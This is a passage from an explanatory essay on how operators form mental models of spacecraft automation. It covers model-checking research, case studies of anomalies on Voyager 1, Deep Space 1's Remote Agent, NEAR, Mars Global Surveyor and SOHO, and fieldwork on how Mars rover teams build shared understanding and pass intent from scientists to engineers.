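The European Space Agency funded a study that applied these ideas to the life support system of Columbus, its laboratory on the International Space Station. Javaux, Wortelen and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Methodology for Analyzing Human-Automation Interactions in Flight Operations* that operators had recorded cases in which procedures failed, and that the researchers suspected people were using them when the system was in an unsuitable internal mode. Wortelen, Sievi and Javaux (2014) found in *Verification Models for Advanced Human-Automation Interaction in Safety Critical Flight Operations* that one flight procedure did produce different results depending on the system's state at the start. The procedure did not list its valid starting states, so they proposed adding them. They also simulated human errors and found that an operator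 who confused two parts of a display would probably not catch the mistake when carrying out the procedure's own checks, because the same confusion affected those too.

Other work has examined an interface or a machine without modelling what its operators believe. In *Formal Verification of a Space System's User Interface with the IVY workbench*, Campos, Sousa and colleagues built a model of the displays from an operations manual and checked properties related to usability. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues used model checking to look for unsafe plans an automated planner might generate. A safe plan can still surprise its operators, as the dust devil film did. No one appears to have published a full comparison between an onboard planner and its operators' mental models.

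One obstacle to a state-by-state comparison is the number of states. If a rover's plan contains 20 activities, each of which could take any of ten durations, the day could unfold in 10²⁰ ways, even before accounting for motor temperatures or battery charge. The result also depends on the order in which the planner processes activities, since an activity placed early can use time or energy that a later one needed.

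The method can work even when a model has a very large number of states. Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Model checking of spacecraft operational designs*, tested it on a model of how a satellite manages its modes, which they enlarged from 9 to 254 interacting state machines. The largest version had 5.9 × 10⁷⁸ states, and one program checked it for deadlocks, in which no part of the system can proceed, in 50 seconds, because it could represent the model's regular structure compactly. When the parts exchanged messages through queues, even the best program ran out of memory beyond 26 to 37 state machines, depending on the length of the queues. A planner that calculates with continuous times, temperatures and energy poses a different kind of problem.

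Analysts can shrink such a problem by replacing numbers with yes-or-no questions, as in the battery example, where the only question is whether the charge is above 55 percent. But they must choose the questions in advance, and the search cannot find a surprise that depends on something they left out. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined exhaustive search with simulations of pilots and aircraft over time to gain some of the advantages of each.

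The operator's model is harder to obtain because it can't be observed directly. Rushby thought it enough to test plausible models, such as one based on training material, since the aim is to find designs that make mistakes likely. This is reasonable when the search finds an error, but a search that finds none covers only the models the analysts thought of, and pilots gave Mauro and colleagues many different explanations of the same events. Interviews can add real examples, although people may not reason under pressure the way they describe. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) proposes learning state machines of human behaviour from computer simulations of cognition. This replaces the analyst's guess about a particular operator with the simulation's assumptions about people in general, which researchers would still have to test against real operators.

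## Surprises discovered hours or days after the spacecraft acted

The captain of the MD-88 noticed the problem with his autopilot as it happened and could level off by pressing a button. Spacecraft operators make similar mistakes about automation, but they find out later and usually cannot take over. Distance also affects what evidence they have, how long they can study it and how many people must agree on a response.

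### Cockpit and spacecraft compared

| | Airliner cockpit | Distant spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| When people notice | Usually within seconds or minutes, often from the aircraft's movement | After the light time at the earliest, and often not until the next scheduled contact |
| Whether they can intervene | A pilot can switch off the automation and fly by hand | A command takes another light time to arrive, and the spacecraft may be unable to receive it |
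| What evidence they have | Displays, the view outside and the feel of the aircraft | Whatever data the spacecraft recorded, kept and managed to send |
| How long they can think | Seconds or minutes in a climb or an approach | Weeks if the spacecraft is stable, but only hours if it is losing power |
| Who must agree | Two pilots, either of whom can act at once | A team of specialists, sometimes with a formal review |

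In early December 2026, a signal from Mars took roughly nine and a half minutes to reach Earth. According to NASA's *Mission Status*, Voyager 1 reached a distance of one light-day, or 25.9 billion kilometres, on 18 November 2026, so its data now arrives a day after it was sent.

To recognise a surprise, operators also need to know what to expect. With a fixed command sequence, they can predict the spacecraft's state accurately and compare the prediction with the telemetry. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) points out that an onboard planner weakens this check, because the spacecraft's day can differ greatly from the prediction without anything being wrong. The planner can also hide a fault by scheduling around it. If a failing battery leaves less energy, for example, the planner may drop a few activities and complete the rest without any error.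 *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues) therefore has the downlink team work out which decisions the software made and why, as well as check the spacecraft's health. Perseverance's team has built tools to help reconstruct such decisions.

Spacecraft operators may have no second source of data to check, whereas a pilot who doubts one display can look at another. An onboard protective response can also cut off the data the operators were using, as happened to Voyager 1's team in October 2024.

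### Voyager 1: working from a missing signal

On 16 October 2024, the team commanded Voyager 1 to turn on one of its heaters, expecting the spacecraft to have ample power for it. NASA gives dates but no clock times for what followed, so the hours below are estimates based on the one-way signal travel time, which was then almost 23 hours.

| Date | At Voyager 1 | What the team knew |
|---|---|---|
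| 16 October (hour 0) | The command has not arrived | They had sent it and expected the heater to come on |
| 17 October (about hour 23) | The command arrives and triggers fault protection, which lowers the transmitter's data rate | Nothing new, because any news needed another 23 hours to reach Earth |
| 18 October (about hour 46) | Fault protection probably acts again and changes transmitters | The antennas could not find the usual signal. The team guessed that the data rate had dropped, and engineers found the altered signal later that day. The spacecraft seemed stable |
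| 19 October (about hour 70) | The backup transmitter is in use | The signal had disappeared completely. The team suspected that fault protection had acted twice more and changed transmitters. Engineers searched for the backup signal and found it |
| 22 October (about day 6) | The backup transmitter is still in use | They still did not know what had triggered fault protection. They sent a command to confirm that the backup transmitter was working |
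| 24 October (about day 8) | The backup transmitter is still in use | They were back in contact with the spacecraft |

Voyager 1 had stopped sending the signal nearly 23 hours before engineers lost it on 19 October. The spacecraft may therefore have switched transmitters while they were concluding that it was stable.

A missing signal has many possible causes, including a dead transmitter or an antenna pointing the wrong way. The team used its mental model of fault protection to narrow them down. It first guessed that the software had lowered the data rate, which would change the form of the signal but not stop it, and engineers found the signal when they looked. The second guess, that the software had switched to the backup S-band transmitter, was harder to test. Voyager 1 had last used that transmitter to communicate with Earth in 1981, and its signal is much fainter than that of the main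 X-band transmitter. The team was not certain that antennas on Earth could detect it at such a distance, so hearing nothing would not have ruled out the guess.

The team did not try to turn the main transmitter back on immediately, because the unknown trigger might still have been present. Waiting left the engineers with very little telemetry for their investigation, since the backup link could not carry science or engineering data. They reactivated the main transmitter in November and resumed collecting science data in the week of 18 November, about a month after the heater command.

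NASA later explained why fault protection had turned off the main transmitter. When the software detects too little power, it turns off nonessential systems. By 2024, the team had already turned off all of these except the science instruments, so the software saved power by switching to a transmitter that used less. The same logic would have had a different effect on a younger spacecraft with more nonessential systems still running.

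Fault protection therefore worked as designed, and the team's expectation about power was wrong. Each Voyager loses about 4 watts a year as its plutonium decays, and the team now measures power to fractions of a watt. The team uses computer models to estimate how much power each system will use, but old components do not always behave as predicted. Several science instruments did better than expected and kept working after the team turned off their heaters, at temperatures lower than any they had been tested at.

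During the data outage of November 2026, Voyager 1's team again had a sparse signal to interpret. The spacecraft was still sending a carrier tone, a plain radio signal with no data (Jspace News, *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage*, 2026). The tone showed that a transmitter was working, but not why the data had stopped. Five days later the team was still confident that data would return (Gohd, *Voyager 1 team, unbowed by communications glitch, celebrates epic 1-light-day distance milestone*, 2026).

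### Remote Agent: an engine that should have stopped

Voyager's engineers noticed that a signal was missing because they knew when it should arrive. A missing signal is harder for operators to notice when software chooses the timing. The Remote Agent Experiment tested such software in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a NASA spacecraft built to try out new technologies. Remote Agent combined an onboard planner, an executive and a program for diagnosing faults. Operators gave it goals, such as photographing certain asteroids, and it worked out the commands.

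The team could not know exactly when each event would happen, but they needed a prediction so that the right specialists would be on duty. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes a "Predicted Events File" that listed the actions and commands the team expected from the software. During the week, the spacecraft departed from expectations in three ways, each with a different cause.

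The first surprise came soon after the experiment began on Monday 17 May. Telemetry showed the planner abandoning far more partial plans than it had in a ground test the day before, although the team believed the conditions were practically identical. It still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the spacecraft and the test computer had different versions of a file listing asteroid targets, so the planner was solving a different problem from the one the operators had assumed.

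At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting as expected. The telemetry showed no other problem, and neither the software nor the spacecraft seemed to be in danger. Radio signals took about 14 minutes to make the round trip around that time, according to SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space*. The team could therefore request more information from the executive and wait for it before deciding whether to stop the experiment.

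This time the software was wrong. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team had found the cause by late afternoon. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for the other to act, so neither could continue. The programmers had left out a safeguard that would have prevented this deadlock. The deadlock occurred only if the two parts ran in an unlucky order, and it had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*. Nayak and colleagues saw the failure as a strong reason for more research on formal verification, which includes model checking.

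The programmers quickly wrote a correction, but the project's managers decided not to send it because it needed more testing. They judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in a shorter run. The team designed and tested a new six-hour experiment overnight, with a procedure to follow if the deadlock recurred, and ran it on Friday.

On Friday a message confirming a change in the engine's state failed to reach Remote Agent. Without it, the software stopped the start-up sequence, which was the correct response to the information it had. Its record of the engine's state no longer matched the real engine, but this did no harm and the experiment continued. Bernard and colleagues note that the team already knew the software was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending the values at regular intervals would have avoided the problem, but the team had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

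### NEAR and Mars Global Surveyor: when the safe state fails

Unlike Deep Space 1 and Voyager 1, NEAR (Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous) did not stay stable while people worked out what had happened. On 20 December 1998, it was due to fire its main engine for 15 minutes to begin matching speed with the asteroid Eros, but the engine shut down within a fraction of a second. Thirty-seven seconds later, NEAR's radio signal disappeared for 27 hours.

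That evening, controllers knew little except that they had lost contact with NEAR. JPL's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Aborted* (1998) reported that they were trying to restore contact and expected that the spacecraft had aborted the burn and entered safe mode. They were right on both counts but did not know that it had then failed to stabilize.

*The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) gives the anomaly review board's account. Starting the engine gave the spacecraft a normal sideways jolt, probably more than 0.15 metres per second squared. The software was set to abort if sideways acceleration exceeded 0.10. The engine had produced a similar jolt in its only previous firing, in July 1997, but nobody had appreciated its significance.

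The abort started a prepared list of commands that lacked one to return control to the reaction wheels, which spin to turn a spacecraft without using fuel. The software instead used large thrusters to turn NEAR towards the Sun, and the spacecraft gained so much rotation that it turned too far. Over the next several hours, it fired its thrusters thousands of times to remove the excess momentum and used 29 kilograms of fuel. Its solar panels pointed away from the Sun for long periods. Fifty-nine minutes after the abort, the voltage fell so low that the spacecraft switched off its data recorders, which erased their contents.

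Signals took 20 minutes and 42 seconds to travel between NEAR and Earth, so a command sent as soon as the abort became visible on Earth would have arrived more than 41 minutes after the abort. By then, NEAR had already begun its first attempt to remove the momentum. Within another 18 minutes, it lost its detailed records.

NEAR eventually stabilised itself and resumed contact. Its team found the cause of the abort within two days, and the engine completed a make-up burn on 3 January 1999, which put NEAR on course to reach Eros 13 months late. Reconstructing the sequence of events took about six weeks because the board had to work from fragments of data left in the computers' memories. The board then ran more than 128 simulations, which reproduced roughly the first 47 minutes after the abort. After that point, the software recovered quickly in the simulations but took hours on the real spacecraft.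 The board never fully explained the difference.

NEAR's trouble began when its software followed a wrong limit and an incomplete list of commands. The board also found errors in the software itself. One caused the software to report a wheel at its maximum speed as stationary, which delayed the first attempt to remove momentum by about seven minutes. Even without a full explanation, the team could safely try the burn again because it understood the abort and could correct the limit and add the missing command.

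Mars Global Surveyor's controllers permanently lost contact with the orbiter after ten years of operation, following an attempt to correct a small inconsistency that damaged its settings. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, traces the loss to September 2005, when operators entered an antenna direction for emergencies into two redundant control systems with slightly different numbers of digits. The difference was harmless in itself, but when the team tried to remove it in June 2006, they wrote the new value to the wrong place in the computer's memory. This disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the antenna direction that the spacecraft would use in an emergency.

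Nothing went visibly wrong for five months. On 2 November 2006, a routine command to move the panels drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The fault protection software wrongly registered the mechanism as stuck and turned the spacecraft to an emergency orientation that exposed one battery to direct sunlight. The power software misclassified the battery's overheating as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it, and the other battery could not supply the whole spacecraft.

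During a scheduled 13-minute contact at the start of these events, controllers saw many alarms, including a report of a stuck panel drive. But the telemetry showed the panel moving freely on its backup controller, and nothing in it indicated immediate danger. The controllers correctly called in engineers. At the next contact, about two hours later, the normal signal was gone because the spacecraft was using the corrupted antenna direction and pointing its antenna away from Earth. The board estimated that both batteries ran down within about 12 hours, while JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* gives 11 hours.

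The following week, the team discovered that some radio science equipment on Earth had recorded a signal from the orbiter a few hours after the first alarms, when there might still have been time to act. The signal had been too weak for the main receivers to detect.

Corrupted settings caused the software to mistakenly diagnose a stuck panel and point the antenna the wrong way. The board also blamed the design, because the emergency orientation was unsafe for a battery and the power software could not distinguish overheating from overcharging. Controllers had expected an emergency response to protect the spacecraft until they could investigate, but this one used up most of the time they had.

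### SOHO: a short delay and a hurried diagnosis

SOHO, the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory, is a European and American spacecraft that observes the Sun from about 1.5 million kilometres away. Radio signals take about five seconds to reach it, so its controllers work almost in real time. In June 1998 they still lost control of it, over a little more than five hours, because they misjudged which of its gyroscopes was working.

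The spacecraft's gyroscopes measured its rotation. Safe mode used Gyro A to stop the spacecraft from rolling, and Gyro B triggered safe mode if it detected excessive roll. Operators sometimes stopped Gyro A from spinning to make it last longer. The onboard software was supposed to restart it if the spacecraft entered safe mode.

*SOHO Mission Interruption Joint NASA/ESA Investigation Board Final Report* (Trella, Greenfield and colleagues, 1998) found that the operations team had modified a command procedure in early 1997 so that it could stop Gyro A. The person who changed it did not know that the procedure also had to switch on the automatic restart. Nobody used this option until 24 June 1998. NASA's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013) adds that SOHO had entered safe mode four times before that day, but the modified commands were not in use then. The team's successful recoveries therefore gave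 it no warning. The changes had been checked separately on a simulator, but never all together.

Trella and colleagues reconstructed the following events, in US Eastern time:

- **7:16 p.m.** Another faulty procedure had left Gyro B reporting 20 times the actual roll rate. This triggered safe mode. Controllers found and corrected the setting, but did not notice that Gyro A had stopped.
- **10:35 p.m.** During the recovery, the computer used Gyro A to control roll. A gyroscope normally gives a small reading even when the spacecraft is still, and the computer corrects for this. Applied to a gyroscope that was not spinning, the correction looked like a slow roll. The computer fired thrusters to cancel it and made the spacecraft roll for real. Gyro B detected the roll and triggered safe mode again.
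- **11:53 p.m.** Gyro A showed no rotation and Gyro B showed some. Controllers decided that Gyro B was faulty and turned it off, which removed the protection against excessive roll.
- **12:38 a.m.** A second attempt at recovery had started the thrusters firing again. This time the roll grew until the spacecraft tilted too far from the Sun and entered safe mode for a third time. With no working measurement of roll, safe mode could not stabilise it.
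- **12:43 a.m.** Controllers lost the last of the telemetry.

The board found no fault on the spacecraft. Wrong instructions had disabled part of its protection, and the software then acted on readings from a stopped gyroscope. The controllers turned off Gyro B, which was correct, because they mistakenly believed that Gyro A was active and that the disagreement between the two meant Gyro B was faulty. They had misunderstood the state of the system, much as a pilot with mode confusion does.

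Controllers could have discovered the mistake. SOHO stored the last three sets of telemetry from before each entry into safe mode, and the written procedure required controllers to examine these and confirm that Gyro A was spinning, but they did neither. The old control room could not display the stored data conveniently, a problem reported in 1994. A new control room could, and the team was using it when the first safe mode began, but they moved back to the old one within four minutes without displaying the data.

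The design also allowed at least 48 hours for diagnosis in safe mode, but the team began its first recovery after about two hours and its second after 46 minutes. The team had taken a similar shortcut in March 1998. That shortcut sent the spacecraft back into safe mode but did no lasting damage, and the board thought this had given the team false confidence. The team was also trying to keep to a crowded schedule. When the second safe mode began, one of the few experts on the spacecraft was comparing simulator results for a later manoeuvre and answering a scientist's request.

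Normal procedure required a review board to meet before anyone declared that a key component had failed. The operations team's manager and an engineer from the manufacturer decided to turn off Gyro B without one. There was time for a review, because SOHO was still pointing at the Sun and generating enough power. A reviewer might have asked why the two gyroscopes disagreed.

A recovery team later regained control of SOHO. By December 1998 all its instruments were working again, but the spacecraft no longer had a spare roll gyroscope, according to the SOHO Re-Certification Board's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998).

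### Whether the delay is worth having

SOHO's controllers could intervene within seconds, and their interventions led to the second and third emergencies. Taking over helps only if people understand what is wrong. Pilots, though, have often practised a simple fallback, such as flying by hand, that works even before they know the cause of a surprise. SOHO's controllers had no such fallback, because their way out of safe mode depended on the gyroscope they had misunderstood.

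Losing direct control still matters. NEAR needed a command to use its reaction wheels, and a crew with a live view might have sent it in time. At a distance of 20 light-minutes, the software had to handle the first 41 minutes without help from the ground. Delay is therefore most harmful when a problem develops faster than a message can make the round trip.

In slower emergencies, the time available depends mainly on how long the spacecraft can maintain its power, temperature and radio link without help. Voyager 1 could spend weeks on its backup transmitter, so its controllers could afford to wait almost two days for the response to each command. Mars Global Surveyor had about half a day, far longer than a radio signal's round trip to Mars. Its controllers ran out of time because they had no usable signal and the spacecraft's emergency response was draining its batteries.

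Accepting a delay to allow careful diagnosis is reasonable only if the waiting state is safe and the team is willing to use it. These cases can't show how often both conditions hold, because agencies set up investigation boards after serious trouble, not after an uneventful week in safe mode. A waiting state should preserve the data from just before the problem, which NEAR's did not. It also depends on settings that may go unused for years, and the Mars Global Surveyor board concluded that the team should have reviewed them periodically.

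## How Mars rover teams build a shared understanding of their rover

On a Mars rover mission, dozens of people discuss what the rover should do before anyone sends it a plan, whereas SOHO's controllers switched off a working gyroscope without calling the review board that might have questioned their decision. To plan well together, the rover team needs a shared mental model, meaning that its members understand the rover similarly enough to make compatible predictions. Nobody has to know everything, so a geologist can judge what grinding a rock might reveal and rely on an engineer to know whether the battery will last.

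Several researchers studied this on the team that ran Spirit and Opportunity, twin rovers that landed on opposite sides of Mars in January 2004. The sociologist Janet Vertesi based her paper *Seeing like a Rover* (2012) on more than two years with the team, and published a book with the same main title in 2015. She attended meetings, interviewed members and worked as an image calibrator, correcting the rovers' pictures for the effects of dust and changing light. But because she is Canadian, US arms-export rules barred her from observing the engineers who controlled the rovers, according to *Pushing Pixels*, The New Inquiry's review of the book. Her evidence is therefore stronger on how scientists formed their expectations than on the engineers who wrote the commands.

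### Seeing like a rover

One team member told Vertesi that after a while "you kind of learn to see like a Rover" (quoted in Mazzotti's review for *Tecnoscienza*). This meant looking at a picture of Mars and judging what a machine with the rover's cameras, wheels and tools could do there. *Distributed Cognition and the Experience of Presence in the Mars Exploration Rover* (Chiappe and Vervaeke, 2021) uses examples from Vertesi's book and other fieldwork. Scientists often worked with the rovers' warped fish-eye pictures without correcting them. With practice, they could tell which rocks were close, which the arm could reach and which its grinding tool could work on.

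They also used their own bodies to reason about the rover. To plan a movement of its arm, a scientist would raise the right upper arm to shoulder height and let the forearm hang at a right angle, with the fist pointing at the ground. The scientist then moved the arm only from side to side at the shoulder and forward from the elbow. The gesture is useful because it leaves out the extra movements a human arm can make. If the fist can't reach a spot under these rules, the rover's instruments probably can't either. Team members had a correct way of making the gesture and could recognise one another by it.

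A panoramic camera operator held her hands to her head to represent the camera's left and right lenses, then turned at the waist to work out how the rover would have to move its arm to photograph a target. Scientists shifted their chairs to try out a drive. According to The Space Review's *Seeing Like A Rover*, Vertesi also saw team members use their feet to act out digging a trench with the wheels. Members adjusted their bodily sense of the rovers as the machines aged. Vertesi came to feel a stiffness that she associated with Spirit's stuck wheel and Opportunity's stiff shoulder joint.

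The team's vocabulary supported the comparison with a human body. *Seeing like the Mars Curiosity Rover* (Nerlich, 2012) notes that members called the panoramic cameras "eyes" and the four instruments on the arm "fingers". But they had to learn where the comparison failed. For example, the cameras could record light that people cannot see, so scientists needed software to turn the data into images they could see.

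That software let them choose what a picture would bring out. Vertesi calls this "drawing as". New Books Network's *Janet Vertesi, Seeing Like a Rover* traces the term to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of "seeing as", which he discussed using a drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. A rover scientist can use false colour, stronger contrast or written notes to make colleagues see a patch of ground as one kind of material rather than another. The scientists maintained that they were amplifying what was already in the data. But the additions could pile up until people lost track of them, and one scientist asked a colleague to mark on an image "what's interpreted and what's real".

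Opportunity's team used these practices to explore Victoria Crater, which is about 800 metres wide. They wanted to drive in and study the rock exposed in its walls, but first they had to find a safe way down. They decided to drive around the rim and photograph the crater from several points, and drew possible stopping places and paths on a picture taken from orbit. They labelled the early versions "draft" so that anyone could suggest changes, put question marks where they needed more information, and revised the map as the discussion went on. The final annotations recorded what they had agreed.

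Scientists noticed bands of different colours in photographs of the rim. These might have been layers laid down by wind or water, which the team hoped to study. But the rover had taken the photographs from too far away to tell, so the scientists used the word "banding", which described only what they could see, rather than "layering", which would have implied how the bands formed. They then used the photographs to work out where to position the rover for a picture that could settle the question.

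The "draft" label, the question marks and the choice of words all recorded how sure the team was, so someone who missed a meeting could see which parts of the map were guesses. Such records help to prevent surprises, because people can easily forget that something began as an assumption. But the question about the bands concerned Mars. If they had turned out not to be layers, the geology would have surprised the team even though the rover behaved as expected.

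### How a meeting turns guesses into a plan

In the conference talk *Seeing Like a Rover*, Vertesi (2019) emphasises that decisions about a distant robot come from interactions in a large group. For Spirit and Opportunity, these took place mainly in a daily planning meeting of scientists and engineers. The meeting began with a file called the "skeleton", which listed when the rover had to recharge and communicate with Earth, and what time was left for science. Groups of scientists with different specialities then proposed observations. They had to give a scientific reason for each one, and anyone could comment.

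The computer scientist William Clancey, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, watched the team in 2004. *Mars Exploration Rover (MER)* (Clancey, 2009) describes a meeting on Opportunity's 25th sol at which the chair lectured experienced field scientists on how to do science. The chair warned them not to grind into rocks just to see what was there, and told them to talk through the hypothesis behind each test. The team did not always follow this rule, especially when it reached a new site, where an observation might be meant only to find out what the ground was made of.

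These procedures made private guesses explicit. A scientist who expected to find a certain mineral had to tell people who might disagree, and one who assumed there was time for two long observations could check that against the skeleton. The team also named each target so that everyone had the same rock in mind. Finally, engineers had to turn the decision into computer code, which Clancey observes left no room for anything tacit.

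Before the meeting ended, the chair asked each person whether they were "happy" with the plan. The rover did not move until every member had confirmed this, according to Mazzotti, and the team had a clear procedure for anyone who was "not happy", which usually meant more discussion. Vertesi thought the poll also committed people to the result by reminding them that they were all "complicit in the day's activity plan".

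The poll therefore gave dissenters a chance to speak and then committed them to the outcome. One of the hardest arguments concerned Home Plate, a small rock formation that Spirit was exploring as the Martian winter approached. James Rice, a geologist on the team, argued for driving around it counter-clockwise. The team chose to go clockwise, mainly for safety, because the rover's solar power was falling and it might get stuck in shadow. Rice told Clancey that this was probably the most "wrenching" discussion of Spirit's mission, but accepted that nobody could really argue with the reason. Nathalie Cabrol, a planetary geologist, was also frustrated at leaving the most interesting rocks in the area, but she argued that "we're going to die" if they did not reach a safe place for the winter.

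Rice and Cabrol disagreed with the decision but shared the prediction behind it, that the rover would soon have less power. People can also agree on a plan while expecting different things from it. Two people may both be happy with a plan that includes a drive, one because she expects the drive to finish by noon and the other because the plan includes a photograph he wanted. Neither has to state a forecast, so they may not discover the difference. Consensus also does little to prevent surprises when everyone has overlooked the same fact, as NEAR's team did with the jolt from its engine.

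The New Inquiry criticises Vertesi's account for emphasising agreement and leaving out how people got onto the team and whose proposals never reached it. Mazzotti, who is more favourable, notes that Vertesi studied daily routine instead of controversies and breakdowns. Studying routine was a reasonable way to learn how people normally form expectations, but it provides less evidence about what they do when an expectation is wrong.

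### When the rover becomes part of the self

Clancey later interviewed six members of the science team and found that their attachment to the rover was more than a planning technique. Rice described the rover as "an extension of each one of us". Cabrol noticed that people who asked for "a picture behind us" would turn their heads without realising it. Another scientist, David Des Marais, said that he and his colleagues at first used engineering diagrams to work out what the rover could reach, but gradually consulted them less because they had gained a sense of the rover's body.

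A rover scientist's sense of what the machine can do is quick to use, and people who share it can understand one another with a gesture. But it is harder to check than a diagram and, like an experienced pilot's mental model, could be wrong without the scientist noticing, for instance after an engineer changed the software or a joint wore out.

Identifying with the rover could also mislead people about its pace. A scientist who imagined standing on Mars could choose a sensible next step and still badly misjudge how long it would take. Rice wanted to hop over a ridge and hit the rocks with a hammer, and at first he found the rovers frustratingly slow. Steve Squyres, the mission's lead scientist, estimated that a rover needed a day to do what a human geologist could do in about 30 seconds.

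Clancey gives another reason for the attachment, which has little to do with prediction. Scientists usually build careers on individual discoveries, but nobody on this mission received separate credit. When team members told others that "the rover is exploring", they also meant that they were exploring, which made the loss of personal recognition easier to bear. Feeling close to the rover is therefore weak evidence that they understood it well.

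Zara Mirmalek, who spent a year at JPL from August 2003 with a NASA group studying how the team worked, saw similar gestures. She also noticed a problem with describing machines as people. *Solar discrepancies* (Mirmalek, 2008) reports that members might call a rover "sad" if its response was delayed, or "temperamental" if it did not respond to commands. Mirmalek found it hard to tell whether a speaker was being playful, did not know the technical cause or was masking a potential problem. Two people could agree that the rover was temperamental while having different faults in mind.

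Some members guarded against this. The rovers' grinding tool was called the Rock Abrasion Tool, or RAT, and its operators joked in private about a rat gnawing cheese. They dropped the joke when planning commands. If anyone in the main workroom misdescribed how the tool ground into rock, the chairman of the company responsible for it corrected them immediately.

NASA gave each science group a 50-inch screen on which members could display an image, draw on it and email the result. Mirmalek found that the scientists rarely used the screens for small discussions. They leaned over paper prints instead, much as geologists lean over a map in the field, and took so many prints away that they were reprimanded.

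### Living on Mars time

People need to know what time it is on Mars before they can predict what a rover is doing. For the first 90 sols, the team worked on Mars time and started about 40 minutes later each day. The two rovers were on opposite sides of the planet, so noon at one was midnight at the other, and a scientist who moved between them also had to shift by half a day. JPL covered the windows with blackout shades so that California sunlight would not confuse people. A note in a hallway complained that the team did not know what time it was.

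Within three weeks of the start of operations, Mirmalek saw people arrive late, miss meetings, doze off and walk into walls. Some drove the wrong way down one-way streets after work. People bought wristwatches adjusted to run on Mars time, but had to readjust them constantly.

Few team members formally raised their difficulties with time. After rehearsals held before the landings, about a quarter listed such difficulties in their presentations, but members' comments in discussion suggested that more than three times as many had experienced them. Mirmalek attributes the later silence largely to an image of space explorers as tireless people who make sacrifices for the mission. Anyone who complained might appear unfit for the next mission. People came to treat exhaustion as proof that they belonged, and asked earlier members whether they had really "lived on Mars time".

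The "happy" poll reveals only the objections people are willing to raise in front of their colleagues, and a tired scientist who no longer follows the discussion may find it easier to agree. Mirmalek's observations make this plausible, though they do not establish how often fatigue affected a decision.

She describes the management of Mars time as a failure within a successful mission. NASA seems to have judged it more favourably, since Spirit's team returned to Mars time in December 2007 to make the most of the shrinking winter daylight. Both views can be right, because working to the rover's day helped the team respond promptly to new data but also tired the people interpreting them.

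### Passing intent from scientists to engineers

The scientists Vertesi studied handed their decisions to engineers she could not observe. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, examined this handover on the later rovers Curiosity and Perseverance. They interviewed ten operators for a total of ten hours. Four had worked only on Curiosity and six on both missions. Nine were from JPL, and seven were veterans of Mars operations. Seven had coordinated the work of others, five had focused on science and five on engineering, and many had held more than one of these roles.

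According to the interviews, the team turns general goals into exact instructions in stages. Scientists first set goals for the next two or three months, using averages such as how far the rover can drive in a day. A second plan covers the next three to five sols, for which the team can estimate the available resources more accurately. The team defines each activity exactly only in the last stage. For example, if a scientist asks for a picture of a rock from a certain angle, engineers run simulations to see whether the request fits, and everyone compares the options on a timeline.

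Scientists start this process with rough ideas of what they want, which change as new data arrive and as engineers tell them what is possible. Chan and colleagues therefore question a common assumption in automated planning research, that people can state their intent perfectly before the planner starts. If they are right, a planner that follows its first instructions could still surprise scientists whose wishes have since become clearer.

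The missions came to depend on people who could explain scientists and engineers to each other. "We struggle with the science to engineering communication," one interviewee said, describing the effort to help engineers understand the scientific purpose behind a request. The teams created several of these roles months after operations began, once they saw the need. Interviewees talked about this work more than any other kind of coordination, and it accounted for about 40 percent of the quotations the researchers classified. But seven of the ten interviewees had coordinating roles, so they would naturally have had a lot to say about it.

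Chan and colleagues' interviews reveal several points where information could have been lost on the way, though they did not measure how much was. One coordinator adapted the message to the listener, giving only the facts to a colleague who liked to decide alone and a recommendation to another. Some narrowed the options before presenting them to the team. Another worked out compromises early, so that everyone felt they were "getting a little something". These habits save time when a plan is due, but they can leave people with a decision and only part of the reasoning behind it.

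Suppose a scientist wants a photograph taken at a particular hour because low sunlight will reveal a rock's texture. If the engineer receives only the target and the camera settings, moving the photograph to noon may look harmless. The rover will carry out the plan correctly, but the useless image will surprise the scientist. An engineer who knew why the hour mattered could have prevented this.

Coordinators also had to keep track of many conversations. One described listening to four online meetings at once during remote work. Such a person may know the plan more fully than anyone else, but the team then depends on them to be present and remember it. Chan and colleagues recommend software that would make the job easier, so that a mission does not rely on a single expert.

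### When agreeing on a plan no longer predicts the day

All this fieldwork concerns rovers that mostly carried out activities as people had planned them. Spirit and Opportunity followed a new command sequence each sol, and Chan and colleagues report that, under normal conditions, a rover departed only minimally from the plan. Once a team had agreed on a plan, it therefore shared a fairly good prediction of what the rover would do.

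Even the early rovers had some autonomy, and bodily reasoning helped less with it. Squyres called them "timid" because small rocks could stop them, and hoped that new software would make them "more courageous". A scientist can use an arm gesture to judge whether an instrument will reach a rock, but not to predict when the driving software will classify a rock as dangerous. That prediction requires knowing the software's rule and what the rover is likely to measure. The same is true of predicting what software that selects its own observation targets will do.

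Perseverance's onboard planner makes a shared understanding harder to build, because people can agree on a plan and still expect different things to happen that day. One may expect the rover to record an optional film in the afternoon, while another assumes the battery will be too low. To share the same expectations, they would need to discuss the likely versions of the day and what would make the planner choose each one.

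Chan and colleagues anticipated this difficulty two years before Perseverance began using the planner routinely. They expected operators to know less about the rover's state while it carried out a plan, and to need to consider many combinations of resources and conditions. They also expected missions to need new specialists to explain the autonomy to scientists, much as coordinators already explained engineering constraints.

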